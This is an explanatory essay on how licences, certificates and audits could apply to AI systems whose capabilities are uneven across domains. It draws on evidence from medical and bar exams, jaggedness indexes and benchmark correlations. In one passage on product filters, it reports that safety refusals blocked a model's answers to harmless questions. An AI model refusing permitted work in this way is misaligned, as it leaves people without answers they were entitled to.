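# Oversight and licensing for AI systems whose capabilities are uneven across domains

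## What do licences, certificates and audits do, and what makes an AI system uneven?

Governments, professions and markets decide whom to trust with skilled work mainly through licences, certificates and audits. An examiner looks at a small part of what a person, firm or product does and draws a conclusion about the rest. Regulators and developers now want to use these instruments on AI systems, where the conclusion is harder to draw because the systems are strong and weak in different places from people. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim, open since 1939, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. The counterexample came from work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists it among the year's AI results in mathematics. In the same month, *An Exam for Active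 Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model solved 3.5 per cent of 85 picture puzzles, while three human participants averaged 96.1 per cent. On one task, counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, all three people were right on all five pictures and the model was wrong on all five.

The counterexample is a single success, so it doesn't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. When they gave five AI systems 68 open problems chosen in advance, the best system solved 3 per cent and the other four solved none. The picture puzzles do have a success rate, but Zhang and colleagues designed them to defeat an observer who takes in an image only once, and gave no credit for near misses. The two results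 therefore show a very high point and a very low point in the model's performance, and don't indicate how well it does everyday work.

### Three instruments and the step they share

A licence is legal permission from an authority to do work that is otherwise forbidden. In the United States, state medical boards license doctors. A board reviews a candidate's degree, supervised training and national examination results to decide whether the candidate is fit to practise medicine. After a complaint and a hearing, the board can suspend or revoke the licence, and a doctor who keeps practising breaks the law.

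Certification has less legal force than a licence. It is a formal statement by a recognised body, often a private one, that a person, product or process meets a stated standard. A licensed American doctor may also hold a certificate from a specialty board that tests knowledge of cardiology. A doctor without one may still lawfully treat heart patients, though many hospitals will want to see it. For a product, the certifying body tests specimens in a laboratory and may inspect the factory periodically. It can remove a holder from its register or forbid the use of its mark, and many certificates lapse unless the holder renews them. A certificate shows only that the holder met the particular standard it names. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, covers how a firm runs its processes, so a firm can meet it while making a mediocre product.

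An audit is an independent examination of evidence, usually a sample, that ends in a conclusion about the whole. It does not grant the audited party anything. A company's auditor checks a selection of transactions, and the controls around them, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. The auditor can withdraw the opinion if facts that would have changed it come to light. More often, the opinion goes out of date because it covers only the year audited.

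Each of these examiners sees only a small part of the work. A British driving test includes about forty minutes on the road, but the licence then allows the holder to drive at night, on motorways and on ice.

Arithmetic can sometimes justify drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. Suppose an auditor draws sixty invoices at random from a large stack and finds no errors. If 5 per cent of the stack were wrong, a clean draw of sixty would turn up less than one time in twenty (0.95 multiplied by itself sixty times is about 0.046), so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 5 per cent. This works because the read and unread invoices come from the same stack. A medical examiner cannot use this method, because the examination questions are not a random draw from the consultations that the candidate will hold over the next forty years, and many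 of them do not resemble a consultation. The examiner has to assume that competence on the tested tasks predicts competence on related untested tasks. This is called the correlation assumption, and it is harder to justify for AI systems.

### Uneven capability

An AI system's capabilities are uneven when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from a human's, so that success on a hard task does not imply success on an easier one. Such capabilities are commonly called "jagged", a term that comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on management consultants working with AI. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains that, among tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, some will lie well within what an AI model can do, some on the edge, and some beyond it.

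People are uneven too, but almost everyone is uneven in the same way. Almost everyone finds it harder to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head than to count the cups on a table. Examiners rely on this shared pattern without noticing it, so no medical board checks whether a candidate can count. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore measure a model against a human population. A model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth, whatever its overall level. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and about one below it on a set of visual puzzles. They also offer a jaggedness index, which summarises such differences in one number. These results depend on which people the model is compared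 with. Contest entrants are better at mathematics than most adults, so a comparison with the general public would have made the same model look more uneven.

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 current models. One asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of task, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already failed, so its scores are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in everyday use. On the exam questions that were also given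 to people, a single human answered 90.8 per cent correctly, while the five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent across the whole set. A model can make fewer mistakes than a person and still be uneven, because its mistakes fall where people would not expect them.

A model can also succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost identical. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four, with the same logic and small changes of name, layout or detail. In most of the groups where one of the twelve best models made any mistakes, it erred on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models erred on the same variant. An examiner who tested only one of the other three would have learned almost nothing about this weakness.

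AI systems can, in the same way, be uneven within a single occupation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) handle 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Both are jobs for an AI engineer, and someone who hired a human engineer for being good at the first would not expect them to do so badly at the second.

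A single overall score hides differences in performance across domains. A capability profile shows them by listing a system's measured performance by task or domain, but someone has to choose what to list. Morris and colleagues discuss broad mental abilities, of which the leading theories recognise ten or twenty; practical skills, of which one European catalogue lists about 14,000; and the ways customers use a model, which change from year to year. A short list can hide a weakness within a broad category, but testing 14,000 skills one at a time is impractical.

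### Too weak somewhere, or too strong

An overseer who has a system's profile may worry that the system is not good enough at its weakest relevant task. A clinic that wants software to read referral letters, check doses and book appointments needs it to do all three properly, because reading letters well does not help a patient who gets the wrong dose. The overseer may also worry that the system is dangerously strong at some task, such as helping to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, in which case its weakness at other tasks is little reassurance.

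Professional licensing developed around the worry that a practitioner may be too weak in an area the work requires. Medical boards don't reject candidates for knowing too much about poisons. The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers concentrate instead on dangerous strengths. As Morris and colleagues note, they look for spikes in abilities that bear on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An average score is of little use for either purpose, since checking for weakness requires the lowest relevant score and checking for danger requires the highest dangerous one.

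The two worries also call for different measures of success. If a system gets a task right nine times in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 per cent. A patient needs the first number to be high, while an attacker who can keep trying until something works needs only the second to be high. Kelly and colleagues measured both for elementary tasks, using groups of four questions, with four attempts at each question. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, got at least one of the sixteen answers right in every group, but it got all sixteen right only 80.5 per cent of the time.

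Evidence also accumulates differently for the abilities a system needs and for dangerous ones. One bad failure on an important task can be reason enough to refuse permission, while many passes don't show how the system would do on untested tasks. When testers look for a dangerous ability, one success is enough to show that the system has it, but repeated failures may only mean that they did not ask in the right way. In both cases, a reassuring conclusion depends on tasks outside the test.

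### Model, product and deployment

When a human professional takes a test, the person examined is the person who will do the work. With AI, an examiner could be testing at least three different things. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A product wraps a model in instructions, tools, filters and an interface. A deployment is one organisation's use of a product, with its own settings, data, users and staff to check the results. Morris and colleagues draw a similar line between the "model layer" and the "system layer", and they allow that the system layer may matter more in practice.

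A product can perform very differently from the model it is built on. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own and to ProofCouncil, a harness (software that organises a model's work) running on the same model. The bare model answered seven correctly, at a cost of $36, and ProofCouncil answered nine, at $1,888. Reviewers found ProofCouncil's citations adequate in seven solutions, against four for the model alone. Tools also changed the results on the picture puzzles. The best bare model in the study by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent of them, while coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, solved between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent. Filters can lower scores. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, lost about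 four percentage points on their strictest measure because safety refusals blocked answers to harmless questions.

An AI system's performance also depends on how the customer uses it. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer, and less reasoning is cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model in the study by Kelly and colleagues, got all sixteen answers right 92.4 per cent of the time at the highest setting and 74.3 per cent at the low setting. A certificate based on the first figure would be of little use to a hospital running the model at the low setting. Other differences between customers don't correspond to any setting. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances through several awkward university portals, using partly outdated guidance documents and a mental list of whom to ring when there is a problem. A system that learned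 to do this at one university would probably have to start again at the next.

The model underlying a product can also change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and began redirecting requests for it to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A licence issued under the old model's name would then have covered a system that the licence's examiners had not examined.

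## Why does a human examination say anything about tasks it did not test?

Every licensing examination depends on the correlation assumption, and examination designers have had to justify it to candidates and sometimes to courts. They do this with a validity argument, the reasoning and evidence that support a particular use of a test score. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, set out such an argument for the bar examination in *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner, 2005). Most American law graduates must pass this examination before they can practise.

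### From an answer to a licence

Suppose a candidate writes an answer about a contract dispute. Graders mark it using rules that the examiners wrote beforehand. The examiners treat the marks on the exam paper as an estimate of how the candidate would do on all the questions they could have set about the same knowledge and skills. They then conclude that someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute can also apply it to a client's. Finally, the board decides whether to grant the licence. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) describe the fuller version of Kane's scheme, which calls these steps scoring, generalization, extrapolation and use. If any step fails, the exam does not support the licensing decision.

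Examiners can support the early steps with routine work. They train graders to mark consistently, survey new practitioners about the problems they meet, and set enough questions to cover the field. Extrapolation is harder to support because, as Margolis and colleagues point out, a candidate who picks the right treatment on a multiple-choice paper may not choose it at a bedside, and the patient's outcome also depends on colleagues and on whether the patient follows the advice. The most convincing evidence would compare the work of people who passed with that of people who failed, but licensing boards cannot collect it because those who fail are not allowed to practise.

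Boards rarely watch candidates do the real job, although this could in principle avoid extrapolation. Kane explains that observers' ratings can be unreliable. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable examination in which observers watched medical students with real patients, but when two observers rated the same student in different situations, their agreement was no better than chance. Examiners also can't expose a client to serious harm to see how a candidate copes, so observation leaves out the work that most needs checking. Kane thinks direct observation suits narrow licences, such as permission to operate one kind of equipment, where an examiner can watch a fair sample of the whole job.

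For a broad profession such as law, he claims only that the examination measures some competencies a lawyer cannot safely lack, with an emphasis on uncommon problems that cause harm if missed. A lawyer ignorant of contract law would endanger clients, but one who knows it well may still be a poor negotiator. Failing is therefore a sound reason to refuse a licence, but passing shows only that the candidate has met some of the requirements.

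The licence nevertheless permits its holder to negotiate. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) objects that boards license lawyers who don't know how to interview a client or deal with an adversary. A board that issues the licence anyway assumes that people who do well on the examination will usually be good enough at the skills it doesn't test.

### How strong does the correlation have to be?

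How safe that assumption is depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two skills rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If both skills follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, candidates who score two standard deviations above average on the tested skill, which is better than about 98 per cent of candidates, will average 2*r* standard deviations above the mean on the untested one. Their scores on the untested skill will spread around that average with a standard deviation √(1 − *r*²) times that of all candidates.

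Suppose *r* is 0.7. These candidates average 1.4 on the untested skill, with a spread of 0.71. To score more than one standard deviation below the general average, a candidate would have to fall more than 2.4 below the group's average. That is 3.36 times the spread, and about 0.04 per cent of the group score that low. If *r* is 0.2, the group's average drops to 0.4, the spread grows to 0.98, and the chance of scoring that low is about 8 per cent. If *r* is zero, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as for anyone picked at random.

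The table extends the example to a candidate who is only average on the tested skill and to a job with ten untested skills. Its last column assumes that those ten skills have nothing in common beyond what the tested skill predicts.

| Correlation | Outstanding candidate is weak on one untested skill | Average candidate is weak on one untested skill | Outstanding candidate is weak on at least one of ten |
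|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 15% | 55% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 82% |

If exam scores have a correlation of 0.7 with skill at an untested task, an average candidate is about as likely to be weak at that task as an outstanding candidate would be at a correlation of 0.2. Boards license many more average candidates than outstanding ones, so even a strong correlation leaves them with some weak practitioners. In a job with many parts, the chances of weakness add up, and at 0.2 even an outstanding candidate is more likely than not to be weak at something. The correlation also describes a particular population. A figure measured among law graduates may hold for next year's law graduates, but it gives no reason to expect the same of candidates who acquired their skills in some other way.

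Correlations among doctors are well below 0.7. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues compared Canadian doctors' scores on a written licensing examination with their scores on a clinical one, which used 20 simulated cases. The overall scores correlated at 0.40. Scores for communicating with patients correlated with the written scores at only 0.14.

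These correlations are low partly because the examiners judged communication in only three or four of the cases, which made the measurement imprecise. Correcting for this raises the two figures to 0.47 and 0.23. The candidates had also all come through medical school, which narrows the range of ability and tends to lower correlations. Even so, a good score on the written paper was weak evidence of how a doctor would talk to patients. By then Canada's licensing authorities had stopped relying on it for this, and from 1993 they tested those skills directly.

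### Do examination scores predict how doctors practise?

Tamblyn and colleagues then followed 3,424 doctors who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. During the changeover to the new rules, 52 of them got a licence without ever passing it, so the study includes a few failing candidates, who normally could not practise and so could not be followed. By 2005 the doctors had received 1,116 complaints, of which the medical authorities upheld 696.

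Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, against 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After the researchers adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the rate in the bottom quarter was still about one and a half times as high. One part of the written examination also predicted complaints. Its questions covered the decisions in a case where a mistake could harm the patient, which is close to what Kane recommends. But the clinical examination's scores for problem-solving, and for taking a history and examining the patient, did not predict complaints, even those about the quality of care, although these skills seem highly relevant to practice.

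In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score on the US national licensing examination was associated with 6 per cent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 per cent. Since about 2.7 per cent of the patients died, this means between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in mortality, and those between hospitals for about 12 per cent. The study came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the examination and has an interest in the result.

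British data show a much steeper relation. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked tens of thousands of results on two sets of postgraduate examinations, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians, to penalties from the General Medical Council, the UK regulator. The penalties ranged from a warning to removal from the register. Doctors at the 2.5th percentile of examination performance were about 12 times as likely to have been penalised as doctors at the 97.5th. Those two points are almost four standard deviations apart, so each standard deviation drop in performance multiplies the odds of a penalty by about 1.9. Only 1.6 per cent of registered doctors received a penalty over roughly eight years.

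Doctors take these examinations after they are licensed, but Wakeford and colleagues report that *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* (Tiffin, Paton and colleagues, 2017) found a similar link for the licensing test that many foreign-trained doctors take in Britain. In both studies, the clinical parts of the examination predicted trouble better than the written parts.

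None of this shows that knowing the examined material makes a doctor safer. Conscientious people may both study harder and take more care with patients. The outcomes are also imperfect measures of practice. The rate of upheld complaints was more than twice as high for doctors in Ontario as for doctors in Quebec, but the Ontario doctors were probably not half as good. According to Margolis and colleagues, Kane gives such studies little weight because anyone who validates an examination against complaints then has to validate the complaints.

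A licensing board can tolerate the first of these problems. It needs examination results to correlate with good practice, and it doesn't much matter to the board whether knowledge or conscientiousness causes the correlation. But the correlation will hold only for candidates whose results and practice share that same cause.

### One patient predicts little about the next

Studies of single cases are less encouraging. In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State and McMaster universities watched doctors and students deal with simulated patients to learn how clinicians solve problems. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that beginners and experts worked in much the same way, forming several hypotheses within minutes and then gathering facts to test them. The experts had better hypotheses, which seemed to depend on what they knew about the particular problem. Success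 on one problem correlated with success on another at only about 0.1 to 0.3, a pattern medical educators call case specificity.

Later work found that students' performance varied even between questions about the same patient. A student might order the right test, for example, and then choose the wrong treatment. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions per case. About 80 per cent of the error in the scores came from variation between questions about the same patient, and comparatively little came from differences between patients.

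Kreiter, in *Case Specificity*, asks whether the weak correlation between scores on different cases might be an artefact of measurement. A rater with a checklist measures clinical skill imprecisely, and two imprecise scores will correlate weakly even when they reflect the same ability. Whether the cause is measurement error or real variation in skill from case to case, an examiner learns little from one case, and the remedy is to set many.

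Testing more cases helps because the quirks of individual cases largely cancel out in the total score. If scores on single cases correlate with one another at 0.2 on average, a standard formula gives a correlation of (20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 0.83, between the total on 20 cases and the total on another 20 like them. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that examiners in their own examination would have to judge communication in about 10 to 14 cases, instead of three or four, before they could reliably pass or fail anyone on it.

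The same 20-case total correlates at only about 0.41 with performance on one further case. So a board can learn a good deal from a long examination about how a doctor will do over a year's patients, but much less about how the doctor will do with the next patient. The calculation also assumes that further cases resemble those in the examination, so it does not apply to kinds of work the examiners never sampled.

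### What examiners take for granted

Kane's *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve* (The Bar Examiner, 2012) lists honesty, conscientiousness and diligence among the essential qualities that the bar exam doesn't test. Bar authorities check candidates' character separately, but they look for serious failings, such as a past felony, and don't measure how honest or diligent an ordinary candidate is.

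In medicine, supervisors also rate trainees on professionalism and communication. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* compared these ratings for 9,340 American doctors with patient complaints about them in their first year after training. Those with the lowest ratings were 1.20 times as likely to be in the highest band for complaints. That is a weak signal, given that supervisors see much more of a trainee's work than examiners do.

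In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes the same gap in driving tests. An American test covers the rules of the road, eyesight and manoeuvres such as parallel parking. The examiner does not deliberately test how the driver responds to a burst tyre, failed brakes or another car running a red light.

The candidate also has to show a birth certificate, which Koopman counts as part of the test. A 12-year-old who drove perfectly would still not get a licence. Being a 16-year-old human is taken as evidence of judgement that nobody examines: coping with ambiguity, thinking about consequences, becoming more cautious when a situation turns unpredictable, and responding reasonably to completely unexpected events.

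Age is a crude proxy for judgement. Newly qualified teenagers crash more often than experienced drivers, and many authorities give them a restricted licence at first, an approach that regulators have adapted for driverless cars. Koopman offers no measurements of the judgement he has in mind, but he needs to assume only that nearly every 16-year-old has some of it, so that an examiner can spend the test on the skills that candidates may lack. Passing the same test would not justify assuming that a car's software has such judgement. Koopman would want evidence that engineers had designed the system rigorously, and would use road tests to confirm that their process had worked.

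Written examinations may also indicate qualities they do not test. Wakeford and colleagues found that examination marks predicted penalties in matters of conduct and trust, which go well beyond knowledge and clinical skill. They suggest that some of the psychological processes that help a person study and practise medicine well also underlie good conduct. If so, a pass is indirect evidence of character, because a person usually needs years of steady work to earn one. An AI system can pass a professional examination without those years of work, so its pass would not provide that evidence.

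### How professions limit what uneven people do

Professions have never relied only on the assumption that people who do well on the tested tasks will also do well on untested ones. An American medical licence is not limited to a specialty, so it does not forbid a psychiatrist to perform heart surgery, but other institutions prevent this.

Specialty board certificates are optional, so researchers can compare doctors who hold one with doctors who don't, a comparison that mandatory licensing rules out. Margolis and colleagues cite studies in which certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones, and in which heart-attack patients had 19 per cent lower mortality under certified doctors. Two of that paper's three authors work for organisations that run medical examinations. Doctors also choose whether to seek a certificate,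 so those who hold one may already have been better doctors. After allowing for licensing scores and other characteristics, Abulela and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in deaths between the patients of certified and uncertified doctors in the Pennsylvania data.

Hospitals narrow the permission further through privileging, in which each hospital decides which procedures a licensed clinician may perform there. A surgeon who wants to remove prostates with a surgical robot would typically submit training records, a log of past cases and references from colleagues. A committee of doctors reviews them and makes a recommendation to the hospital's governing body. An experienced colleague often observes the first few operations, and the hospital reviews the surgeon's privileges every few years. The committee has little need to extrapolate because it sees a sample of the same procedure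 the surgeon wants to perform. The permission applies only at that hospital, and another hospital, with different staff and equipment, makes its own decision.

Aviation authorities limit which aircraft a pilot may command. In the United States, to command a large or jet-powered aeroplane, a pilot needs a type rating for that design as well as a pilot's licence. A captain with twenty years on the Boeing 737 still has to train and pass a test on the Airbus A320 before commanding one. Kane thinks direct testing works for narrow licences like this, and simulators let examiners include engine fires and other emergencies that they could not safely stage in the air.

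Regulators still have to decide which aircraft belong to the same type, and that decision rests on the correlation assumption. American regulators put the 737 MAX under the existing 737 rating, and pilots of the previous version could move to it after a short computer-based course. The course did not cover new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The regulators then required simulator training.

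No list of procedures or machines can cover every problem that a patient or client may bring. Professional codes in medicine and law therefore require practitioners to recognise the limits of their competence, and to refer cases beyond those limits or consult someone who knows more. A family doctor who can't identify a rash sends the patient to a dermatologist, and no examiner needs to know in advance that this doctor is weak on rashes. The duty applies to each individual case, which is where examination scores are least informative. It works only if the doctor notices that a case is beyond their competence. Koopman considers people moderately good at knowing when they are unsure of what is going on, but overconfident doctors are the least likely to refer patients, even though they most need to.

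## How uneven are AI systems, and can the unevenness be measured?

An examiner will want to know how uneven a model is and in which domains. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is an attempt to quantify this unevenness.

### A profile and an index

The calculation converts each score in a capability profile to a human scale. It subtracts a human group's average score on a task from the model's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A result of +1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the group's average, or about as well as someone in the group's top 16 per cent.

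On some tasks the result would be enormous, because people hardly differ from one another or cannot do the task at all. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the extremes, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. They call the resulting list a jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the numbers in the list:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

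Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average clipped score. A model that is ahead of or behind people by the same margin on every task has an index of 0.

The worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
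|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two converted scores. The gap is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives indexes of about 1.5 and 0.9. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, scored higher on both tests, but it improved more on the puzzles, so its profile looks more even.

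Morris and colleagues are right to offer this only as an illustration, because a different pair of tasks might have raised the index. The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score in the contest converts to +2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve there, and any large gain had to come from the puzzles, where it would narrow the gap. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still look slightly uneven, with an index of 0.47, because a perfect score on the puzzles converts to only +1.57.

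Using more tasks would help with the first problem, but clipping creates another. If a model goes from four standard deviations above people to eight, its clipped score stays at +3, so the index can fall even as the model's greatest strength grows. Like any single score, the index also doesn't show where the weak spots are. Finding them requires the full profile, with human scores for every task. Morris and colleagues leave measuring actual models this way to later research.

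### Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

Models that score well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) tend to score well on others, despite contrasts such as the one between counting and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Both are well above the 0.40 correlation that Tamblyn and colleagues found between Canadian doctors' written and clinical examination scores.

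Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. They summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people.

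Studies of AI models have mostly found an even larger general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was an early exception. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that even in that study the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models and found one general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. They prefer to call it achievement, since a model may do well on many tests because it has absorbed a lot of material. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.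 Krakauer's own figure is 90 per cent, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

The share of variation that the largest dimension explains depends heavily on which models and tests are included. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a more varied set of benchmarks, it is only about half. The neuropsychological study interprets its high figure as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

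Testing old and new models together also inflates the correlations. If five-year-olds and adults took the same tests, almost every skill would correlate with every other, because the adults would be better at everything. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on mathematics and 30 and 20 on coding, while two new ones score 80 and 90 on mathematics and 90 and 80 on coding. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95.

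Both Krakauer and Epoch AI warn of this effect, and Krakauer tried to reduce it by analysing models from one period at a time. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, one dimension accounted for 64 per cent and the average correlation was 0.43. This difference is only weak evidence of growing specialisation, because the later group contains just four models. The scores of four models can vary along at most three dimensions, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

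For licensing, the cause of the general factor matters as much as its size. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but results would differ on tasks that no developer had worked on. A good model would probably be good at these too in the deep world, as the correlation assumption requires, while in the contingent world its benchmark scores would do little to predict how well it did.

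Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest dimension of its data. Models that score high on this dimension are good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. The dimension is only borderline statistically significant, though, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

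### How a general factor can coexist with an inhuman profile

The correlations are consistent with the finding that models are weak in some areas where people are strong, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another, while a jaggedness profile describes how one model differs from people. The table shows three invented models, with scores converted to the human scale.

| | Mathematics | Counting objects | Jaggedness index |
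|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Model B | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Model C | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |

The correlation between mathematics and counting is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet all three models are three standard deviations worse at counting than at mathematics by human standards. Factor analysis cannot detect this gap because it first subtracts the models' average score on each test, which removes any weakness they share.

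So if a new model scores +2 in mathematics, the general factor justifies expecting it to count better than most other models. An authority that licensed the model based on a human examination would be assuming that it counts as well as a person with the same score, which the general factor doesn't justify.

A regulator would struggle to get round this by comparing models only with other models, because the gap between one ability and another differs a great deal from model to model. If every model counted three standard deviations worse than it calculated, one measurement of that gap would be enough to correct all later examinations. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues compared groups of questions in text alone with groups that used pictures. On their strictest measure, which requires a right answer on every attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 percentage points lower with pictures,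 while Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored 46.4 points lower.

### Do models fail at what people find hard?

Examiners who order questions by difficulty assume that a candidate who can answer the hard ones can also answer the easy ones. Researchers have long doubted that this holds for machines. Morris and colleagues trace the doubt to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning needed far less computation than basic perception. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that a language model may solve extremely hard college mathematics problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

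The models tested on Humanity's First Exam now make few arithmetic mistakes, but their order of difficulty is the reverse of the human one, even across the exam's broad categories. People answered 76 per cent of the mathematical and rule-following questions correctly and 84 per cent of the visual ones, while the models averaged 98 per cent and 83 per cent respectively. These percentages come from somewhat different sets of questions, so Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of difficulty.

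The choice of questions probably exaggerates the reversal. The selection kept only questions that at least one model had failed and that looked easy for a person. The first rule removed questions that everyone finds easy, and the second removed those that everyone finds hard. Including both kinds would have made human and model scores agree more. The human volunteers also worked without calculators or word processors, which made mistakes more likely on tasks such as listing the capital letters in a sentence.

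*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that people and models tend to fail on the same problems. It tested both on 160 problems in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation of some facts. The share of people who solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that solved it, after adjusting for text length. People were right 84.6 per cent of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but 48.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed.

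The two results are compatible if human difficulty predicts model performance fairly well within one kind of verbal reasoning but poorly across different kinds of task. Kelly and colleagues have some evidence against even the narrower claim. Models averaged 89 per cent on questions that all four volunteers had solved and 93 per cent on those that only three had solved, and the pattern was similar among the visual questions alone. But four volunteers are too few to grade difficulty finely. If all the questions were equally hard and each person had a nine-in-ten chance of solving each one, all four volunteers would still solve only about two thirds of the questions, and exactly three would solve most of the rest.

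An examiner could reasonably use the abductive-reasoning result to skip the easy problems of that type once a model had solved the hard ones, but not to skip testing whether the model can read a chart.

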